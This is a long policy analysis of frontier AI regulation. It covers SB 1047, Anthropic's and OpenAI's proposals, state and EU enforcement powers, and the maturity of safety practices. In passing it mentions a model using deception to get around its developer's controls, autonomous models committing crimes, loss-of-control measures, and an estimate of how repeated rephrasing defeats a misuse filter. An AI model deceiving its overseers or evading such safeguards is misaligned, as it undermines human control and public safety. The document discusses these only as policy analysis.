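# Giving an AI regulator enforcement power before safety best practices are mature

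## The 2024 dispute over California's proposed AI regulator

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. These models may help to cure diseases, but they may also help someone design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, so legislators have looked for ways to make developers take precautions. One way is to create a public agency that can act against companies whose precautions fall short. But researchers are still working out how to make frontier models safe and what good safety requirements would be. Should such an agency be able to enforce requirements now?

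California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the dilemma by quoting the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, precautions based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even unable to reduce the risk.

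Much of the disagreement concerns timing. Pre-harm enforcement lets a regulator impose penalties or orders for inadequate safety measures before anyone has come to harm. Post-harm liability is a legal duty to pay for damage that has occurred. Most industries are subject to both. For example, a fire inspector can fine a hotel for a locked exit, and a court can make the hotel compensate its guests after a fire.

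Frontier developers had meanwhile begun to write safety frameworks, which are plans for testing their own models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards the models need. Typically, the company tests each new generation of models for the ability to contribute to a catastrophe and applies stricter safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. By July 2024, according to a letter from Anthropic (2024) to the California Assembly, at least four companies had adopted such frameworks, and 16 had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. No American law required the companies to keep these commitments.

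### What the bill would have done

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. That summer, Anthropic and others criticized the 3 July version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any existing model.

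The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

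The bill required a developer to write and follow a safety framework, which it called a safety and security protocol, before training such a model. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the bill did not list approved safeguards. The protocol had to specify which tests and results would be enough for that assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained.

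The key term here was "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill did not specify how far short of certainty a developer could stop. A regulator or court would therefore have to make an adequacy judgement, a finding on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have shaped that judgement. Housed in the state's Government Operations Agency under a five-member board, it would have issued guidance, standards and best practices, including more specific requirements under the bill's general duties. The bill required developers to "consider" this guidance but not to follow it. The Division would also have reviewed the annual certifications, advised on possible violations, and drafted model jury instructions on telling strong protocols from weak ones.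 From 2027 it would have reset the computing threshold each year.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued over a breach of any provision. Civil penalties would not have required any harm to have occurred. They could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold. A court could have ordered a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Developers would not have needed a licence before release, a point the Assembly committee stressed against claims to the contrary, and the state would have had no general authority to stop a model's release or restrict one already released.

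### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic sent its letter, headed "support if amended", to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July 2024. The company expected models capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the danger. But it objected to broad enforcement before any harm had occurred.

1. Best practices in AI safety are still a matter of research. Anthropic offered itself as the example. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months on the company's own safety framework, the first in the industry, and applying it to one product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities".
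2. Enforcing before harm means defining what is adequate. To fine a company for a poor framework, the state has to decide what a good one contains. Anthropic expected this to end in prescriptive rules, which name the specific measures a company must take, and it saw the new agency as a consequence of the same need.
3. The new agency would lack first-hand experience of developing frontier models. It would be setting standards in a fast-moving technical field under a mandate that Anthropic called "broad yet vague", which left room for officials' own opinions or political aims.
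4. The agency's errors would lock in poor practice and burden innovation. Safety frameworks were "wet clay", in Anthropic's phrase, and detailed rules could harden them in a bad shape. The name for this is entrenchment: a required practice persists after better knowledge has shown it to be useless or harmful. Anthropic added that the costs might reach start-ups and independent developers as well as the largest companies.
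5. Liability for actual catastrophes gives better incentives. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to look for whatever really prevents one. It can draw on knowledge of its own systems, and it can change its methods as soon as it learns something.

Anthropic concluded that the state should require developers to publish a safety framework, let them decide what it contains, and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. It said that the legislature should eliminate the Frontier Model Division, and that an existing agency could handle the modest job of raising the size threshold for covered models.

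Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in its framework had materially contributed, even if a customer or a terrorist had directly caused the harm. Anthropic argued that courts would rightly not hold a laptop maker liable for an attacker's planning on its machine, because the maker cannot prevent it. An AI developer can, at least in principle, train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The scheme still requires a judgement of whether the framework was adequate, but a court makes it after the catastrophe, when there is a known failure to examine.

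Anthropic also kept three grounds on which the state could act before any harm, and accounts that leave them out overstate its position. The state could act if a company failed to develop, publish or implement a safety framework. It could act against materially false statements about one. And it could act on an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The word "implement" matters, because a company that published an impressive plan and then ignored it would have broken the law on the spot. (A shorter summary earlier in the letter mentions only honesty and transparency, which may be why readers miss the rest.)

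The exception for imminent risk is the least developed, because Anthropic did not explain which officials would recognise such a risk in time without the Division. Anthropic also wanted to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, arguing that a short deadline distracts the people dealing with the incident.

### The answer from the bill's supporters

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Wiener gave the fullest reply to the argument that safety practices were immature in a podcast interview on 5 August, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024). He said that the tests already existed, that the large companies had promised at the White House and in Seoul to carry them out, and that his bill would require them to keep that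 promise. The companies would choose the tests. A developer would have to evaluate its model reasonably and, if it found a real risk of catastrophe, take reasonable steps to reduce that risk, but it would not have to prove that the model was harmless.

This answers the charge that the bill demanded the impossible, but it does not show that passing the tests companies run gives reasonable assurance of anything. When Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, asked how the developer of an openly downloadable model could give such assurance about a bad actor abroad, Wiener replied that he was not a technologist and pointed to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

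The Assembly committee, which favoured the bill, had found a similar problem in June. The bill held a developer responsible for its model even after others had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. But OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee wrote of guaranteeing safety across that range that "it is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let the Division revise the threshold as evidence came in. At least on this point, the committee's finding supported Anthropic's first premise.

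Wiener said the Division had "very, very little authority" and that he was "not wedded" to it. By his account, it would receive reports and, after a few years, adjust the computing threshold, while the Attorney General handled enforcement. This understated the Division's role under his own bill, which also had it write standards and draft jury instructions. But Anthropic overstated that role when it described an agency dictating safety measures, since developers only had to consider the guidance. The Division's actual influence would probably have fallen between the two accounts. A judge deciding whether a protocol gave reasonable assurance would have had few other official documents to consult, and courts might well have come to treat the non-binding standards as requirements.

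Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely. The Assembly committee had given the reason for such enforcement by quoting the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which wrote that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

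Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, told Lovely that the bill was about who decides the safety standards, and that the people deciding at present could "fit in a minivan". Her objection applies even if Anthropic is right about the state of the science, because someone has to choose the standards either way, and under Anthropic's scheme the companies do. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman, had called the bill premature because AI safety science was "still in its infancy", and industry lobbyists said much the same. Lovely observed that the companies applied that caution to regulation but not to building more powerful systems.

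### The amendments and the second letter

On 15 August Wiener amended the bill heavily. Calvin set out the changes for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main remaining tasks (updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) to the Government Operations Agency, under a board that grew from five members to nine. Civil penalties for inadequate safety measures now required actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amendments also removed the perjury clause.

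The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would weigh the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers helps when there is no settled practice, because a court can judge whether a company did worse than its peers without knowing what the ideal safeguard would be. But if the whole industry is careless, the comparison would not show that any company fell short.

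Not every change favoured the companies. Compulsory annual audits were to start in 2026 instead of 2028, and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports stayed. The July text had allowed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only where there was harm or imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition. Calvin said this was because California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Even with that limit, the Attorney General could seek an injunction before harm occurred.

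Anthropic wrote again on 21 August, in a letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic was much less worried about innovation than before, but it still had two worries about pre-harm enforcement: the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with a duty as open-ended as reasonable care, and the Attorney General's injunctions were "a vector for overreach".

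In July, Anthropic had cited the youth of the field as a reason for the state to hold back. In its second letter, in August, it cited this as a reason not to prescribe too much too early, but also as a reason to push companies to develop the science, as the bill would. It conceded that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It added that prescriptive rules like those that work for aircraft and cars might make sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years".

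Anthropic also predicted in the letter that serious misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cyberattacks might become possible in as little as one to three years. By that estimate, the danger could arrive before the rules that were meant to wait for better knowledge. Anthropic called this a "genuinely difficult dilemma" and proposed adaptable regulation that would rely on outside auditors, incentives, and duties to have a safety process without prescribing what is in it.

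### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate gave final approval a day later, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom's reasons only partly overlapped with Anthropic's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill would also apply stringent standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He did share part of the first premise, writing that strategies against catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" and that regulation had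 to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

But Newsom did not complain that regulators were inexperienced, and he did not propose liability as a substitute for prevention. He agreed with Wiener that the state should act before harm occurs, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He wanted safety protocols, proactive guardrails, and severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he accepted the case against pre-harm enforcement.

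In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the message contradictory because Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that their voluntary commitments were admirable but unenforceable.

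California and other governments have since passed laws on frontier models, but the argument over pre-harm enforcement has continued after the failure of the bill that started it. The argument's premises are independent, so someone can accept that safety practice is immature and still doubt that an agency must have built a frontier model to judge one, or that the threat of a lawsuit would make companies careful enough. The following sections therefore examine each premise separately. Anthropic has also changed its position, and in June 2026 it asked for a government power to block the release of models.

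## Six kinds of enforcement power and what each requires a regulator to know

In 2024 Anthropic objected to punishing a company for a poor safety framework, because the state would first have to know what a good one contains. To punish a company for ignoring its own framework, which Anthropic accepted, a regulator only has to compare a document with what happened. Whether a young agency should have "enforcement power" therefore depends on which power someone has in mind. There are at least six, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

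1. The power to demand information, such as test results, incident reports or access to the model itself.
2. The power to punish false statements about a model's risks or the company's precautions.
3. The power to require a safety plan and adherence to it. This creates a process duty: the company must analyse its own risks, write a plan, follow it and revise it, but it largely decides what the plan contains.
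4. The power to judge whether the plan is adequate.
5. The power to block a release.
6. The power to restrict a model already in use, for instance by limiting who may use it or by taking it off the market.

Blocking power includes both stopping a release and restricting a model after release. The six powers are listed in order of intrusiveness, which is not quite the same as ranking them by difficulty.

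### One release under all six powers

A hypothetical company, Alder, is about to release a model called Alder 5. Under its safety framework, Alder first tests whether biology students can better plan how to produce a dangerous virus with the model's help than with a search engine alone. If they can, the company adds a filter that refuses dangerous requests and pays outside experts to attack the filter for two weeks. The students did better with Alder 5, so the company added the filter, which stopped 97 percent of the dangerous requests in a test set.

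A regulator that can demand information can find all this out. It needs to know roughly which records exist and how to keep them secure, since a description of how to beat the filter is dangerous. It does not need to know whether 97 percent is a good result. A badly aimed demand wastes the company's time, and a leak could do real damage, but the regulator can correct most mistakes by asking a better question next time. It is more likely that officials who do not know what to ask for will collect hundreds of pages and miss the important result.

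Suppose next that Alder claims in its public report that the outside experts found no way past the filter, while the experts' own notes list three. The regulator must establish what Alder claimed, what was true and what Alder knew, as prosecutors do when a company misleads investors. None of that requires a theory of AI safety. A vaguer claim is harder to disprove. If Alder had written that the model "poses no significant risk of catastrophe", the regulator would need to know how large the risk was to prove the statement false. A mistaken accusation loses a company money and damages its reputation, and if regulators make many of them, companies will publish as little as they can.

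Perhaps Alder told the truth but gave its experts five days instead of the planned two weeks. Officials who enforce adherence to a plan need some technical literacy, for example to notice that the company tested an earlier, weaker version of the model than the one it released. They still do not need to know how long the experts should have had. They could mistakenly punish an improvement if Alder replaced an outdated test with a better one without updating its plan. Enforcement may also lead the company to promise less. Alder's next framework might offer only "appropriate expert testing", which is so vague that nobody could show the company had broken its promise.

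Suppose that Alder did everything it promised and described it honestly. The regulator would still have to make an adequacy judgement about whether its precautions were good enough. That requires knowing whether a test on students predicts what a determined group could do over several months, and how well a filter that blocks 97 percent of attempts works against people who keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who rephrased a request ten times would have a chance of 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent, of getting past the filter at least once. But an attacker learns from each refusal, and the company may close the account after the third, so the true figure could be far higher or far lower. Even if the regulator knew the true figure, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

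The lack of settled practice first becomes a serious problem here. If the regulator wrongly approves the filter, the public gets a worthless official assurance. If it wrongly rejects the filter, Alder will probably install whatever the regulator prefers, and other companies will copy Alder to stay out of trouble.

To block the release of Alder 5 because the filter is inadequate, the regulator must make the same judgement and also estimate what people lose while they wait. It must decide before the public has used the model, when there is the least evidence about it. A mistaken block deprives Alder of revenue and its customers of the model's benefits for as long as it lasts, while mistakenly allowing the release could lead to deaths. But a regulator can block a release on much simpler grounds. If the law forbids release until the company has filed its test results, officials only have to check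 whether Alder has filed them.

Six months after release, hospitals and software firms have built products on Alder 5. An order to restrict it could stop their services overnight, so the regulator has to know who depends on the model and what they would use instead. If Alder had let people download the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), the regulator could not recall the copies. But the regulator now has six months of evidence from actual use. If Alder's records show a terrorist group getting useful answers past the filter, nobody has to settle what the student test predicted. Restricting a model after such an incident may depend less on disputed science than approving its safeguards did before release.

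The finding that lets a regulator act is separate from the remedy it then imposes. Immature science makes some findings unreliable, especially findings about whether a safeguard is good enough. A small fine for an inadequate plan can require a much harder finding than a drastic remedy does.

### Where the current laws stand

By the summer of 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The EU AI Act is older, but the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

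| Power | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Set reports and incident notices | The same, and an office can add reporting duties | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Documents on request, and access to the model |
| Punish false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for information given to the Commission |
| Require a plan and adherence | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, mainly through a code of practice |
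| Judge adequacy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Block a release | No | Only for lack of a registration | Only for lack of a registration | Yes |
| Restrict a released model | No | Only for lack of a registration | Only for lack of a registration | Yes |

The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 computing operations and places the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must manage any foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's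 weights and the risks of using the model inside the company.

The law sets no minimum for any of these topics. A framework that accurately described weak safeguards would apparently comply, as long as the company applied them. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This removes much of the difficulty with a claim such as "no significant risk", because an honest company that misjudged an uncertain danger has a defence.

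SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. California can punish a developer for not publishing a framework, lying about its framework or failing to follow it, and the developer has 15 days to report a safety incident, as Anthropic wanted. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But California did not adopt Anthropic's proposed exception for imminent catastrophe as a state power, and SB 53 gives that authority no new way to stop the danger.

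Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that ceiling from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company under the full set of duties, and 0.005 percent for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Such a fine punishes mainly through publicity, unless the Attorney General can show many separate violations.

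#### New York's new office

Accounts of New York's penalties differ, partly because the statute changed. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) shows an earlier version with a $10 million ceiling. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that version with one that lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The grounds are the same as in California: a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a company's failure to follow its own framework.

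New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. This office can impose penalties without going to court, but only over registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, every large developer has to file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and pay a share of the office's costs. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing or for not correcting false information in its filing. It can also recover any unpaid share of its costs. If the office suspects a false safety report or a broken promise, it has to leave the lawsuit to the Attorney General.

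No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This is in form among the most drastic rules in any of the state laws, since it forbids a company to operate at all. But the office needs almost no knowledge of AI to enforce it, because a developer breaks the rule by operating without having filed a form and paid a bill. The act names daily penalties as the office's sanction and gives it no explicit power to shut a model down.

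The office can also make rules, which brings New York closer than California to the Frontier Model Division that Wiener dropped from SB 1047. It may adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or supply more information after an incident. These powers all concern information, and it would be a stretch to read them as a power to prescribe safeguards. A company and the office may still argue in court about how much detail a framework needs. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. A prosecutor in New York could therefore argue that a vague framework does not comply, which would mean judging how well the document is written but not yet whether the safeguards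 are adequate.

California handled outdated definitions more cautiously. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make the change.

#### Auditors in Illinois

All three states depend heavily on companies to report on themselves. If Alder gave its experts five days instead of two weeks, a prosecutor would probably learn of it from Alder or an employee. To address this, California protects safety staff who report violations and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

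The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds outside auditors. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. It sees unredacted documents, although the developer may confine the review to its own premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied and where it departed from the requirements. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

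In Alder's case, such an auditor would establish that the experts had five days, but would have no duty to say whether two weeks would have been enough. The auditor's assessment of internal controls and its recommendations come closer to judging quality, but a developer doesn't violate the law just because its auditor thinks its safeguards could be better. The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, with the same $1 million and $3 million penalty ceilings as in New York. Illinois also copied New York's registration rule and its $1,000 daily penalty. The Illinois rule starts on 1 January 2027, and the state's emergency management agency can impose the penalty.

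### The European Union's wider powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission all six powers. The Commission can investigate a model, find its safeguards inadequate and take it off the market, although the Act does not require companies to get a licence before release.

The information power alone goes well beyond anything in the American laws. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could have large effects across the European market. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may demand access to the model's weights and source code, the computers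 that run it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. This access may extend to every level that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging so that the company cannot see which tests the officials run. Using such access takes considerable skill, which the AI Office may or may not have.

The adequacy judgement arises under *Article 55*, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A provider can rely on an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. If Alder had rejected the code and designed its own tests, Commission officials would have had to decide whether the student test and the 97 percent filter were adequate. Anthropic thought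 a government could not yet make that judgement well.

If officials are dissatisfied, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets them request that a provider take steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, adopt safeguards against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. They can request safeguards only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the most drastic request, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, has no such condition and is limited only by the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as a step for the most extreme cases. A cautious Commission would surely treat it that way, but the article leaves much to the Commission's discretion.

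The same article also lets officials act with less knowledge. They can first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers safeguards of its own, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to competition law, where companies settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Officials still need to know enough to recognise a poor offer, but the company, which knows its model best, designs the remedy.

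These measures are called requests, but under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act, misleading answers and refusals of access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in any of the three states. The provider has a right to be heard before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

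The Commission can also act before it finishes investigating. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound on first examination. How much science this blocking power requires depends on the infringement, because the Commission can easily establish a refusal to hand over documents within a week but would find it harder to establish that a safeguard is inadequate in that time.

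### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of these powers. In June 2026, two companies covered by the state laws published proposals for one, and they made nearly opposite choices about what a federal agency should be able to do.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce that already tests models by agreement with developers. Congress would first give CAISI permanent status, money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, then recommend improvements, but it would have no authority "to approve or block deployments".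 The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

If CAISI did not finish its evaluation by a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from delays caused by the agency's lack of staff or computers. But it would also let developers release models without a completed evaluation when CAISI is short of staff, which is most likely when several companies have new models ready at once.

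OpenAI's scheme therefore includes an adequacy judgement but gives it no legal force, which limits the damage from a wrong judgement. Alder could publish a rebuttal and carry on if CAISI misunderstood its filter, but it could do the same if CAISI was right, and the public would have to hope that embarrassment or customers changed the company's mind. OpenAI did add the consequence that federal agencies would not use frontier systems without a recognised evaluation. It also called for enforceable penalties for breaches of transparency, reporting and safety obligations, and for yearly audits like those in Illinois. The blueprint praised the White House's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, which rules out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI's own scheme also avoids licensing.

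Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) went further than the company had in 2024. It proposed applying the rules to companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, starting at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Whatever else a government chose, the framework recommended a ban on intentionally false or misleading statements and penalties for failing to carry out required evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, which would avoid the problem of California's fixed maximum.

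Anthropic then wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offered a set of options for this, not a single design, and said that governments could start with something lighter. In the main option, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
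- The independent evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or reviews its risk assessments, was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, or forbid the company to release further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. So if Alder had released Alder 5 without a proper evaluation, the agency would usually block the release of Alder 6 and leave Alder 5 in use.

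Anthropic paired these remedies with possible limits on the agency, which a legislature could combine as it liked. Under one, which Anthropic called "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. Under another, the agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. It could issue a provisional order against an imminent catastrophe, but the order would lapse if a court did not uphold it. A third would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would give developers a fast appeal.

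The limit on discretion would let Anthropic's agency act but stop it from judging the safeguards for itself, while OpenAI's agency could judge them but had no power to act. Anthropic's version does more to address the worry about inexperienced officials than a general blocking power would, because an ordinary regulator can recognise a missing report or an evaluator with a conflict of interest. A regulator would find it harder to tell whether an evaluator had enough time and access, since nobody has settled how long a proper evaluation takes.

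The finding of significant risk is the most difficult of the four. A developer that reports a high risk from its own model gives the agency grounds to stop it, so the developer has a strong incentive to find that the risk is low. An honest finding would usually have to come from the independent evaluator. Anthropic expected companies to look for lenient evaluators, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also admitted that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The evaluators would face the same questions about Alder's filter that the regulator could not answer: what the student test predicts, how the filter holds up against persistent attackers, and how much risk is left.

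## When a safety practice counts as mature, and where AI safety stands

Anthropic's admission that independent evaluation is not yet mature leaves open what maturity would look like. Hotel sprinklers are a good example of it. Engineers can set fire to two identical rooms, only one of which has a sprinkler, and measure the difference. Other laboratories get the same result, fire-safety experts accept it, and most cities have inspectors who can tell whether a hotel's sprinklers work. A safety practice is mature if it passes the same four tests:

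1. Someone has measured its effect on the harm it should prevent.
2. Independent teams have reproduced the result.
3. Experts agree that it works and on when to use it.
4. Enough trained people can check whether a company is doing it properly.

A mature practice needs evidence that it works, as well as agreement and trained people. For centuries European doctors agreed that bleeding a patient could cure a fever, and thousands of people were trained to do it, but nobody had compared the patients they bled with patients they did not bleed. When a few physicians made that comparison in the nineteenth century, they found little benefit.

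AI developers could easily share a habit of this kind, since there are few of them and they read each other's safety plans. Safety frameworks are common among them and may be good practice, but nobody has yet shown that they are. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report found limited evidence that developers' shared measures work in the long run. It also noted that no standardised external audits exist, so outsiders know little about how faithfully companies follow their own frameworks.

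### How current practices score

The table gives rough grades for eight practices as of late 2026. For a test or measure of a model, the "effect" is how well the result predicts what the model can or will do in the real world.

| Practice | Effect measured | Result reproduced | Experts agree | Enough people to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Not for AI | Not for AI | Yes | Yes |
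| Incident reporting | Not for AI | Not for AI | On the duty, but not on what counts as an incident | Partly |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Partly | Largely | Largely |
| Cyber capability tests | Partly | Partly | No | Few |
| Biological capability tests | Partly | Little | No | Few |
| Safeguards against misuse | Partly | In doubt | On using several layers, but not on how much protection is enough | Few |
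| Measures of loss of control | No | No | No | Very few |
| Measures of automated AI research | No | No | No | Very few |

The practices near the top of the table borrow most of their methods from other fields. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined what each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would need in order to work. Khan judged whistleblower protection one of the easiest to put into law, because legislators can copy it from existing statutes on financial misconduct and from California's SB 53. A court deciding whether an AI company fired an engineer for reporting a danger faces much the same question as it would if a bank had fired an employee for reporting misconduct. The main weakness is that the blueprint would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining the term, so an employee could not be sure which reports the law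 covered.

Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but Khan pointed out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic proposed a definition for AI that covers four kinds of event. One is the theft of a model's weights, which is fairly easy to recognise. Another is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Two engineers could disagree in good faith about whether the same logs showed this. Any definition would also leave a gap, because developers cannot see what happens on the computers of people who download their models.

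Model weights are files, so protecting them is largely ordinary computer security, a field with decades of experience and many trained people. Anthropic recommended regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to get at the weights, including by acting as insiders. These tests can show that a company's defences are inadequate, but not that they would stop attackers with far more time and tools, which a foreign intelligence service may have.

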